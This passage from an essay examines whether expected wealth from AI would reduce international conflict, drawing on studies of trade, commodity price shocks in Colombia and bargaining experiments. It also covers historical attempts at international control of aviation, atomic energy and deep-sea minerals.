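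Researchers disagree about which part of development brings peace. In *A Modern Peace?*, an exploratory analysis of World Bank data on economic sectors, Chatagnier and Castelli (2016) find that states with more industrialised economies are less likely to enter fatal conflicts, whether or not they are democratic or capitalist. Mousseau (2012), in *Capitalist Development and Civil War*, instead credits market capitalism, meaning an economy where most people earn their living through contracts with strangers. He argues that such people have a personal interest in peace and in courts that treat everyone alike. His evidence concerns civil wars, but he makes the same argument about wars between states.

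If Mousseau is right, AI could make a country much richer while weakening what makes it peaceful. People who lived on payments from the government or from the owners of AI companies would no longer depend on contracts with strangers. A GDP forecast would then be of little use in predicting how peaceful the country was likely to be.

Gartzke also concluded that economic conditions explain the peace between democracies. Allan Dafoe disputed this in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011), finding that the link between democracy and peace returned once he corrected what he regarded as errors in the analysis. Gartzke's study also covers 1950 to 1992, when most rich capitalist countries were allies of the United States and shared an enemy, so it is hard to tell how much of their peace came from wealth. Britain and Germany were two of the richest countries and traded heavily with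 each other when they went to war in 1914.

One of Gartzke's mechanisms could already apply to AI. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so a crisis that threatened the AI industry would cost shareholders money immediately, years before most of the wealth existed. This gives governments some reason for restraint now, but only if they care about their stock markets.

### Trade that a state expects to keep or lose

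It is unclear whether trade makes great powers more peaceful. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* describes two opposed theories. Liberals hold that trade discourages war, which would interrupt it. Realists reply that trade makes a state vulnerable, so it may use force to secure the resources and markets it needs. Snyder says considerable evidence supports both theories.

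The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), proposes that heavy trade gives a state good reason to stay at peace as long as its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect rivals to cut it off, the state may decide to fight while it still can. Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States, attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after Washington stopped the sales in 1941.

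In an invented example, a state gains 100 units a year from trade. If other states cut it off, it ends up 50 units worse off than if it had never traded, because its industries have come to rely on imports.

| Chance of keeping access | Expected value of trade | Expected value if gains and losses are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85 | 850 |
| 50% | 25 | 250 |
| 20% | −20 | −200 |

Suppose war is worth 10 units to a state after subtracting its costs, and is the better choice if the chance of keeping access to trade is below 40%. Making trade ten times as valuable lowers this threshold only to 34%. If victory also becomes ten times as valuable, the threshold stays at 40%. Greater expected wealth therefore makes a state more peaceful if it is confident of access and more desperate if it expects exclusion.

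Copeland's theory is the most relevant of these to AI because it concerns expectations. It suggests that governments should worry less about how much wealth their rivals expect AI to create than about whether those rivals expect to receive any of it. If China believed that AI would transform the world economy but that the United States would permanently deny it the best chips and models, it would be in the bottom row of the table. Benefit sharing could move China to a higher row if it expected the sharing to last.

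He tests the theory with case studies of great-power conflicts from 1790 to 1991 and, as an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book explains, applies it to relations between the United States and China. His next book, *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), covers 250 years of American foreign policy, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Case studies can show what leaders wrote and said before they chose war, but they show less clearly what caused the choice, since a leader who wants war for other reasons may still cite lost markets. Hostility can also cause pessimism about trade, because a government planning an attack will expect an embargo.

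AI might make trade less important. If robots and automated research let a country produce at home what it now imports, losing access to trade would hurt it less. The country would have less reason to attack out of fear of being cut off, but also less to lose by breaking with its trading partners.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of wealth on conflict. Within a country, economists have a better method. When the world price of a product changes for reasons unrelated to a local war, they can compare conflict in areas that produce a lot of it with conflict in areas that produce little. This is a *natural experiment*, in which outside events change conditions roughly as an experimenter would have.

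*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) applied this method to the civil war in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas were fighting the government and right-wing paramilitaries, private armies that often colluded with government forces. The paper compared records of attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 municipalities between 1988 and 2005 with the world prices of what each municipality produced.

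More money could increase or reduce violence. Higher wages raise the *opportunity cost* of fighting, meaning what a recruit gives up by leaving an ordinary job. But a richer area also offers more to steal, which Dube and Vargas call the *rapacity effect*. Violence should fall if wages rise faster than the rewards of theft, and increase if they rise more slowly. Coffee prices mainly affect wages because coffee needs many workers, while oil prices mainly affect how much there is to steal because oil needs few.

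Price changes for the two products had opposite effects on violence. Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. As a result, the average coffee-growing municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more war deaths, compared with other areas. Wages and working hours also fell more there. When oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality increased by an extra 14%. Kidnappings of politicians and community leaders also increased.

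Armed groups in Colombia were well placed to respond to both incentives. In their 2009 draft, Dube and Vargas report that paramilitaries paid regular wages above the legal minimum and drilled so many holes in the main oil pipeline that people called it "the flute". The mayors of six oil towns handed one group control of more than half their budgets.

Dube and Vargas checked other explanations. Satellite images showed that farmers in coffee areas were no more likely than farmers elsewhere to switch to coca, the plant used to make cocaine. The pattern also held for six other exports. Violence fell when sugar, bananas, palm oil or tobacco became more valuable and rose when coal or gold did.

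The difference between crops and oil in Colombia also appears elsewhere. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) found 46 studies of natural experiments from around the world and combined the estimates from the 37 that could be put on a common scale. On average across all commodities, price changes had no effect on armed conflict. Higher farm prices reduced it, while higher prices for oil, and for minerals that people can dig up by hand, increased it.

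The oil result is steadier than the result for farm products. When Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ between studies, the estimate for oil stayed the same, but the estimate for farm products fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the variation in the farm results may come from how people grow the crops. Blair and colleagues cite a study by Benjamin Crost and Joseph Felter in which higher banana prices worsened conflict only where bananas came from large plantations, and not where they came from small farms, which use more labour.

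### Would an AI economy be more like coffee or oil?

Dube and Vargas's reasoning implies that the answer depends on how much of the new income goes to workers. The first row below shows roughly how rich countries divide their income today, and the other figures are invented. Capital income is what owners of machines, software, land and buildings receive.

| Economy | Output | Wages | Capital income | Capital income per unit of wages |
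|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.7 |
| Ten times larger, workers' share unchanged | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0.7 |
| Ten times larger, workers' share falls to 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 9 |

Workers are better off than today in both of the larger economies, but in the last one the prize has grown more than twentyfold while wages have less than doubled. An economy in which AI and robots do most of the work would look like that one and resemble the oil case. Moll and Imas consider it plausible that people would spend much of their new income on things that still need human workers, which would make the economy more like the coffee case.

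AI differs from oil in how easily someone can take it. Blair and colleagues use the word *lootable* for goods that are valuable for their weight, need little skill or equipment to produce and are hard to defend, such as diamonds in a riverbed. A data centre is almost the opposite, since it is huge and fragile, and whoever captured it would need skilled staff and a supply of new chips. A trained AI model is much easier to take because a thief can copy its files onto a few hard drives, though running it still requires computing power. AI might therefore encourage spying more than invasion.

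Groups could also fight over the government itself, since it controls the territory and its taxes. If most income came from a few AI companies, whoever ran the state could live on taxes from those companies without needing the cooperation of millions of workers. Oil states already work somewhat like this. The Colombian evidence therefore applies most directly to struggles for power inside a country that AI has made rich.

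This evidence applies only loosely to wars between great powers. Blair and colleagues did not cover disputes between states. The wage effect works because poor people join armed groups when they have no better job, but governments decide whether states go to war, and drones don't need wages. For a rich government, the main economic cost of war is the output it could lose, which grows with the economy even if hardly anyone works.

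Because of its timing, expected wealth looks more like oil than either row for the larger economies suggests. People cannot live today on wages they might earn in 2040, so expected growth adds little to what they give up by fighting now. But the prize for winning can grow as soon as people expect the wealth. Blair and colleagues give the example of rebels who have raised money by selling "booty futures", or rights to resources they have not yet captured. Still, expecting a good job next year gives a person some reason not to risk dying in a fight now.

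Oil discoveries offer a more direct test of whether expected wealth causes conflict, because production usually begins several years after a discovery. *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?* (Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels, 2014) found that giant discoveries raised the chance of conflict within a country by about 5 to 8 percentage points, especially where there had been recent fighting or coups. The estimate includes years after production began, so it doesn't isolate the effect of expecting the oil. *Oil and Conflict* (Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui, 2013) found that the link between oil reserves and the outbreak of civil war disappeared after accounting for lasting differences between countries. The evidence that expected wealth alone starts civil wars is therefore weak.

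### Do people share less when more is at stake?

Drexler's argument assumes that a modest share of an enormous total will satisfy people. Economists can test this with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and, if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject unfair offers of small sums, giving up money to punish the proposer.

Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in poor villages in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth most of a year's work. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers, to see how people responded to them. As the sum grew, players became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage, and with 20,000 rupees at stake they rejected almost no offers.

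This is a thousandfold increase, as in Drexler's example, and the result supports him. A tenth of a very large sum was too valuable to refuse out of resentment. But the villagers had no reason to fear what the other player would do with the rest. A state offered a tenth of the wealth from AI would have to consider whether its rival would use the other nine tenths to dominate it, which is the problem in Powell's model.

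A 2019 meta-analysis by Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay found that larger stakes had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game. In games where the other player could not refuse the offer, larger stakes made people slightly less generous.

*Split or Steal?* by Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) provides evidence on whether people cooperate with a partner when a lot of money is at stake. It studied 287 episodes of the British game show *Golden Balls*, which ended with two contestants each secretly choosing to split or steal a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, they got nothing. Contestants chose to split 53% of the time.

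Game show contestants split small jackpots more often than large ones. But what counted as small depended on the context. Contestants who had seen much larger sums earlier in the show treated hundreds of pounds as trivial and were unusually willing to share them. The researchers call such sums "big peanuts". Expected abundance could affect governments similarly. Concessions that would normally seem expensive, such as paying for inspectors or giving up some chip sales, may look minor beside the wealth that leaders expect later. But those leaders might be less willing to share once that wealth was within reach.

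These experiments suggest that larger stakes alone don't destroy cooperation. Most players in the UCLA experiment by McBride and Skaperdas chose conflict once it paid better, but they could eliminate their rival for good, whereas contestants on *Golden Balls* could only take the money. Individuals playing once are also a poor model of governments, which have advisers, voters and armies, and have to deal with each other again.

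### Growing up with growth

Growth could also make people more cooperative by reducing *zero-sum thinking*, the belief that one person's or group's gain tends to be another's loss. Someone who thinks this way would see little point in an agreement to share the gains from AI, because they would expect the other side's share to come out of their own.

*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents and asked whether gains come at others' expense in four settings, including trade between countries. People who saw one setting as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too, so the paper combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, which averaged about 0.51.

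People whose families had moved up the income scale thought in less zero-sum terms. Each step up from their parents' position on a five-step scale was associated with a score about 0.02 lower on an index of zero-sum thinking. Moving down made no clear difference. Much of AI's promised wealth might not reduce zero-sum thinking in this way, because the finding concerns a family's position relative to others, which doesn't change if everyone becomes ten times richer.

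Absolute growth seems to matter as well. Younger Americans think in more zero-sum terms than older ones, which Chinoy and colleagues attribute to slower growth during their childhoods, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. To separate growth from age, the researchers used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether people can only get rich at others' expense. They compared 91,029 people's answers with average economic growth in their country during their first 20 years. People who grew up with faster growth gave less zero-sum answers, even after the researchers allowed for age, year of birth and differences between countries.

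The effect is small. Each extra percentage point of annual growth throughout childhood lowers the answer by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so raising growth from 2% to 4.5% would lower it by 0.01. If the relationship held at 15% growth, which is far beyond most of the data, the answer would fall by about 0.05. That is similar to the gap in the American survey between immigrants and people whose families have lived in the country for generations, although the two surveys used different questions.

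It would also come too late for the first agreements on AI. A leader who is 60 in 2040 will have grown up in the 1980s and 1990s, before any growth from AI. Chinoy and colleagues add that zero-sum thinking can persist after the conditions that produced it have gone. They measured the growth people had lived through, not the growth people expected, so their results aren't evidence that a forecast would have the same effect. As with spending on safety, people may respond much less to forecast wealth than to wealth they have experienced.

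The surveys don't show how zero-sum thinking affects foreign policy either. Americans who see the world in more zero-sum terms favour stricter limits on immigration, but also more redistribution from rich to poor. In a country that expected to lose the AI race, such voters might oppose a treaty that helped the leading country and still demand a share of its wealth.

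## Aircraft and atomic power: promised benefits and plans for international control

Aircraft and atomic energy show what governments did when they expected a new technology to transform the world. In the first half of the twentieth century, politicians, scientists and officials in Britain and the United States proposed putting aviation, and later atomic energy, under international control. The historian Waqar Zaidi explains in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that supporters thought both technologies could either destroy cities or bring nations together, and wanted an international body to ensure that they brought nations together.

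### Airliners for the League of Nations

Between the world wars, many people expected aviation to unite nations through trade and travel. Supporters of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations (UN), thought that aircraft would inevitably spread, but that an international organisation could run them. The most radical proposal Zaidi describes from the early 1930s, during disarmament talks in Geneva, would have transferred existing airlines and air forces to the League.

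The plans included airlines because a country could convert its airliners into bombers. A ban on air forces alone would have favoured whichever country had the most civil aircraft. But under international ownership, governments would have had to give up an industry they expected to become valuable.

Zaidi traces support for these plans to national enthusiasm for aviation and British strength in the air, as well as to fear of bombing. In the 1940s, according to Zaidi, American supporters of an international air force also included a lobby that wanted peacekeeping work for the wartime aircraft industry. Diplomats included such a force in their 1944 blueprint for the UN. The UN Charter still provides for it, but nobody ever formed it.

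Late in 1944, delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago to settle the rules for postwar civil aviation. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run the main long-distance routes, but found little support. Britain wanted a powerful regulator, while the United States, which had built most of the Allies' transport planes, wanted airlines to compete freely. Zaidi notes that internationalists in both countries still saw the aeroplane as a source of global prosperity, but designed their proposals to protect their own country's commercial interests.

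The Chicago convention confirmed that each state controls the airspace above it and created the International Civil Aviation Organization to set technical standards, but it did not regulate military aircraft. The delegates could not agree on a general exchange of commercial rights, so governments negotiated routes in pairs, as Britain and the United States did in Bermuda in 1946. This outcome fits Fearon's model of bargaining, because governments all wanted more air travel but disagreed about the terms.

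The benefits of aviation still came, with airlines carrying about 9 million passengers in 1945 and more than 4 billion in 2019. Countries agreed on common standards more easily than on routes because all airlines gained from shared radio procedures and safety rules, and no country had to give up part of the market.

### An atomic agency built around peaceful uses

After the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, supporters of international control turned their attention to atomic energy. In March 1946, five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a UN agency that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after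 the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal.

The consultants thought inspectors alone could never enforce a ban. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that an agency that only policed would attract the kind of people who had joined America's prohibition squads, while one that also developed power and medicine could recruit talented scientists. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the official American proposal that followed, adds that such an agency would have the knowledge to recognise secret weapons work. Inspection would also be simpler, because any dangerous plant the agency did not run would be a clear sign of cheating.

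Peaceful benefits were therefore part of the enforcement system as well as a reward for joining. But they also ruled out the simplest agreement, a complete ban. The consultants acknowledged that governments would have had a strong reason to ban atomic energy if it had been useful only for bombs. Since it had other uses, countries would want reactors, and somebody would have to guard them. The consultants hoped to supply uranium and other fuel in a "denatured" form that nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible.

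The consultants were cautious about the benefits of atomic power. They relied on a panel of scientists who expected demonstration plants within a few years but thought fitting them into the economy would take much longer. The panel saw atomic power as a supplement to coal and oil, and thought that radioactive materials for research and cancer treatment might prove more valuable. Many others expected much more from atomic power. In his memoirs, which Baruch College quotes, the financier Bernard Baruch called the peaceful uses "limitless". When Baruch presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, The Spectator (1946) remarked that there had been room for just one more great speech on the horrors and magnificent prospects of atomic energy, and asked for a factual study of both.

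### Who would move first?

Baruch kept the idea of an international agency but gave private industry a larger role and added severe punishments. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons. The table compares the three plans.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The agency runs them | Private firms can run them under the agency's supervision | States keep control |
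| Plants that can make bomb material | The agency runs them | The agency runs them | States keep control |
| American bombs | The US gives them up in the final stage | The US gives them up once controls work | The US destroys them within three months |
| Violations | An early warning lets other states respond | Swift punishment that no state can veto | States punish offenders under their own laws, and the veto remains |

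The main dispute was about the order of events. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, explains that the Soviet Union wanted to abolish the weapons first and the United States wanted to establish controls first. If the Americans destroyed their bombs first, they couldn't be sure that other countries weren't building some. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and research while the United States still had bombs and could abandon the process.

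According to Zaidi and Dafoe, US commerce secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

Baruch also insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Critics thought this made little practical difference, because the only real sanction against a great power would be a threat of war, which other countries could make without a UN vote.

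In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Benefits, fear and distrust

Soviet diplomats objected to the plan on economic as well as military grounds. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko described the proposed agency as a kind of international trust that American monopolies would control. A year earlier, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he had argued that international management would lead countries to divide the profits according to their shares. He also rejected outside interference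 in a state's economic life. The more a government expected its industry to depend on atomic power, the more dangerous it would seem to let a body dominated by its rivals own the plants.

Some of this may have been a pretext. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway's account for the Wilson Center suggests Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

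American support was also weak. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that its plan would end nearly all of the United States' advantages in atomic energy. Many officials wanted to keep the bomb to defend Europe and expected to stay ahead of the Soviet Union for years. One war plan assumed the American monopoly, which ended in 1949, would probably last until 1956.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough problems to make it fail. They emphasise the order of the stages, Soviet fear of inspection, conflicts over Europe and Iran, and both sides' lack of real commitment. A dispute over how to divide the peaceful benefits is not one of their main explanations. Hopes for atomic power shaped the agency's design but didn't give either government enough reason to accept the security risks.

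As an invented example, suppose atomic power would eventually have raised Soviet output by 3%, and joining the agency would have brought that gain five years sooner. Joining would then have been worth 15% of one year's output. If inspections also raised the chance of a ruinous attack by one percentage point, and such an attack would have destroyed more than fifteen years' worth of output, the Soviet Union would have done better to refuse. It had some reason to fear an attack. In 1949, the American military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

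A much larger benefit could change the calculation. If the technology multiplied output by ten, getting it five years sooner would be worth 45 years of present output. But an attack would also do more damage, because it could destroy the larger future economy. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore good evidence that modest expected benefits do not overcome fear, but much weaker evidence about benefits as large as those in the highest AI forecasts.

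The Soviet Union could also expect to develop atomic power without the agency, which made an offer of shared benefits worth less to it. It opened a small nuclear power station in 1954, and its delegate soon told a United Nations committee that atomic energy would play a great part in the country's electricity supply.

### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower tried putting the benefits first. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, he proposed that the nuclear powers donate uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency. The agency's special purpose would be to bring "abundant electrical energy" to parts of the world that lacked power. He argued that governments could start this plan without the suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would cause.

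Relative gains still mattered. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its position in the Cold War. The arms race also continued. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the two countries' arsenals grew from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to travel effortlessly, live much longer and know of famines only from history. People still disagree about whether he meant ordinary nuclear power or fusion, which his commission was studying in secret. In either case, he predicted much more than the Acheson-Lilienthal report had.

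The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people want to copy for AI, opened in 1957. Under its statute, it was to spread the benefits of atomic energy and check that countries did not use its help for military purposes. India objected to strict checks because they would apply to countries that needed help but not to the powers that already had bombs.

The IAEA never became the uranium bank that Eisenhower had described. Countries preferred to get reactors and fuel directly from the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and other suppliers, who could choose their customers and set their own conditions. The agency did not receive uranium for its own fuel reserve until 2019.

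### Technology in exchange for inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, turned these arrangements into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear materials. In return, they gained a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

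Countries gained security as well as technology by joining. A country had less need for a bomb if its neighbours promised not to build one, and some members could rely on American or Soviet protection. This makes it hard to tell how many would have signed without the promise of nuclear power.

Expected profits made inspection harder to negotiate. West Germany and Japan hoped to build large nuclear industries and worried that inspectors would expose their commercial secrets while American and British companies escaped inspection. In response, the United States and Britain offered in 1967 to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. The rules that followed limited routine inspections mainly to agreed points at sites governments had declared.

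This protected commercial secrets but allowed some weapons work to go undetected. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections, yet inspectors discovered the scale of its secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then asked members to give inspectors wider access, and many agreed. Vaynman and Volpe expect inspection and commercial secrecy to conflict in the same way over AI.

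### Did sharing reactors spread the bomb?

Some countries used civilian help to build weapons. In 1956, Canada agreed to give India the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and described it as a peaceful explosion. Pakistan's programme relied on designs for uranium centrifuges that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, where he worked for a contractor in the civilian fuel industry.

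In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats, and more likely to succeed in building a bomb. The cause is difficult to establish, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow linked weapons programmes to some of the IAEA's technical aid, particularly help with producing and processing nuclear fuel.

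Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. He found that more countries began seeking nuclear weapons before they had a nuclear power programme than after. A power programme gives a country skills useful for making weapons, but it also attracts attention that can expose secret weapons work. A country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment for its programme is also easier to punish. In the 1970s, the United States used this dependence to press South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work that could have led to a bomb.

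Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of help, including training and research reactors, while Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity. A country that knows how to make plutonium can use that knowledge without its supplier, but a country that buys fuel every year has to stay on good terms with the seller. Sharing a technology's output, or access that the supplier can withdraw, seems safer than sharing the means to produce it. It also gives the recipient less independence, which is why India and other countries wanted more than that.

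### Fusion as a shared project

At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion power. Their joint statement described fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, as an "essentially inexhaustible" source of energy for all mankind. Their proposal led to ITER, an experimental reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France.

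Europe pays nearly half of the construction costs and the other members pay about 9% each, mostly by making parts for the reactor. All members can use the knowledge the project produces. Each member also gains skills and contracts during construction, which avoids the main difficulty with a promise to share later profits.

Cooperation was also easier because it required little trust. ITER does not limit its members' weapons or prevent them from running their own fusion programmes. Fusion power was so distant that neither superpower had much reason to fear the other's progress, and scientists had been sharing most of this research openly since 1958. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a major arms treaty in 1987, but it dealt with missiles and inspections, and there is little reason to think it depended on cooperation over fusion.

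When ITER's seven members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to start operating in 2016. A 2024 revision put the start of research in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039. Even then, ITER will not generate electricity. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. Russia continued to supply parts after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Rivals can evidently keep working together towards a long-delayed benefit, at least when continuing requires little of them and threatens none of them.

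### When the benefits come late

Nuclear power also fell far short of expectations. In 1974, the IAEA forecast that the world could have as much as 4,450 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Lilienthal had already changed his mind by 1963. In lectures that year, which Zaidi quotes, he said that he and other experts had been following "a myth" when they treated the atom as a single, overwhelming problem that needed one grand solution.

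The treaty survived this disappointment. Its original term was 25 years, and in 1995 more than 170 members extended it indefinitely, although only about thirty countries had nuclear power stations. The promise of technology probably helped governments accept the treaty, but most members must have had other reasons to stay, such as keeping their neighbours from building bombs or maintaining good relations with the United States.

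The treaty says that members without nuclear weapons should share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Nobody ever supplied this service, but that did little damage to the treaty, perhaps because few countries had made plans that depended on it. Export restrictions caused more resentment. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries limited sales of sensitive equipment, and many developing countries complained that this broke the promise to share technology.

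Suppliers had offered India nuclear technology for its future benefits, but India gained the ability to make plutonium for a bomb first. The CIRUS reactor started up in 1960, nine years before India's first nuclear power station began supplying electricity.

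## Deep-sea minerals: a treaty designed around expected riches

In the 1970s governments spent nine years bargaining over the income from deep-sea mining, an industry that still doesn't exist, whereas they already had reactors when they discussed atomic power. The minerals were mostly *nodules*, potato-sized lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The British research ship Challenger found them in 1873, but nobody proposed mining them until the early 1950s, according to *Economic Aspects of Nodule Mining* (Mero, 1977).

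The high expectations came mainly from John Mero, an American engineer. In a 1965 book, he estimated how long the metal in the Pacific's nodules would last at the world's 1960 rate of use.

| Metal | Supply in Pacific nodules | Known supply on land |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6,000 years | 40 years |
| Nickel | 150,000 years | 100 years |
| Cobalt | 200,000 years | 40 years |
| Manganese | 400,000 years | 100 years |

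Mero thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for $28.50 and sell its metal for $40 to $100. But those were prices for metals that were still scarce. By his own figures, a mining operation that met all American demand for nickel would also produce twice as much cobalt as the country used and three times as much manganese. If prices had fallen by 29%, the poorest nodules would have made no profit.

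### Pardo's proposal

Mero's figures reached governments through Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, who quoted them in a long speech on 1 November 1967. The record of the morning session, the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), shows that he was as worried as he was hopeful. He expected technically advanced countries to claim the ocean floor within a few years, partly to install weapons there. He also expected cheap metal from nodules to hurt countries that exported the same metals from mines on land.

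The law did little to prevent a scramble. An early essay in the magazine Resources, *Deep Sea Mining*, explains that most people thought nodules belonged to whoever got them into a boat first. Pardo wanted an international agency to control the seabed instead. He estimated that by 1975 it could have $5 billion a year left over for poor countries, nearly as much as rich countries then gave in total official aid. He proposed that the seabed be the *common heritage of mankind*. No state could own it, all would help manage it and share the proceeds, and they would use it only for peaceful purposes.

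Some people thought Pardo was too early. He quoted a US congressman who asked "why the rush?" and warned that new legal barriers would discourage investment before anyone was able to mine.

The General Assembly called for a halt to seabed mining in 1969, over the opposition of many industrial states, and adopted the common heritage principle in 1970 without a dissenting vote. Governments dealt with Pardo's military fears quickly but did not agree on the minerals until 1994. A treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed opened for signature in 1971, little more than three years after his speech. The ban required little sacrifice because submarines could carry missiles and stay hidden, so neither superpower had much use for nuclear weapons on the seabed.

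### What the expected wealth put into the treaty

At the conference on the law of the sea, which met from 1973 to 1982, developing countries wanted an international authority to do all the mining. One speaker at the UN committee that prepared the conference said the essential purpose of the authority's mining arm was to acquire revenue, according to a record in the CIA's archive. Industrial countries wanted an authority that did little more than license companies.

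They compromised on a "parallel system". A company that wanted to mine had to identify two sites of equal value, and the new International Seabed Authority would keep one of them for itself or for developing countries. Part XI of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea set out the other terms:

- **The Enterprise.** The Authority would own an international mining company, the Enterprise. Member states would lend it half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its debts for the other half.
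- **Technology transfer.** If the Enterprise couldn't buy mining technology on the open market, companies with contracts had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms.
- **Production limits.** For up to 25 years, a ceiling tied to world demand for nickel would protect mines on land.
- **Revenue sharing.** Companies could pay the Authority 5% of the value of their metal, rising to 12% after ten years, or a smaller charge plus a share of their profits that could reach 70%. The Authority would distribute the money, with special regard for poor countries.

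The production ceiling shows how precisely negotiators planned for a boom. In any year, the combined nickel output of seabed mines could not exceed the growth in annual demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth since then. If the world used 700,000 tonnes a year, roughly the 1980 level, and demand grew by 3% a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 126,000 tonnes. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes of that for the Enterprise and limited every other mine to 46,500, which would leave too little for two full-size private mines.

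The dispute was only partly between rich and poor countries. Canada, a large nickel producer, wanted production limits, as did Zaire and Zambia, which exported cobalt and copper. Governments could already guess who would gain, which is supposed to make agreement harder. A few Western and Japanese companies had the technology, and the countries with mines on land knew they would face new competition.

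Nobody could examine the accounts of a working mine, so many delegates settling the payments relied on a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that estimated what a mine might cost and earn. James Sebenius, who served in the American delegation, later argued that the model helped because neither side had built it to support its own position. The model also showed that high charges in a mine's early years could make the mine unprofitable. Even so, a United Nations record from 1979 describes the seabed negotiators as working from "assumptions which might prove to be wrong".

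One apparent sign of a coming mining boom was a CIA cover story. In 1974 an enormous ship belonging to the businessman Howard Hughes went to the Pacific, supposedly to mine nodules but really to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The press exposed the operation in 1975. The National's *The secret on the ocean floor* quotes David Sharp, who had worked on it, as calling the news "a sudden shock" to mining companies.

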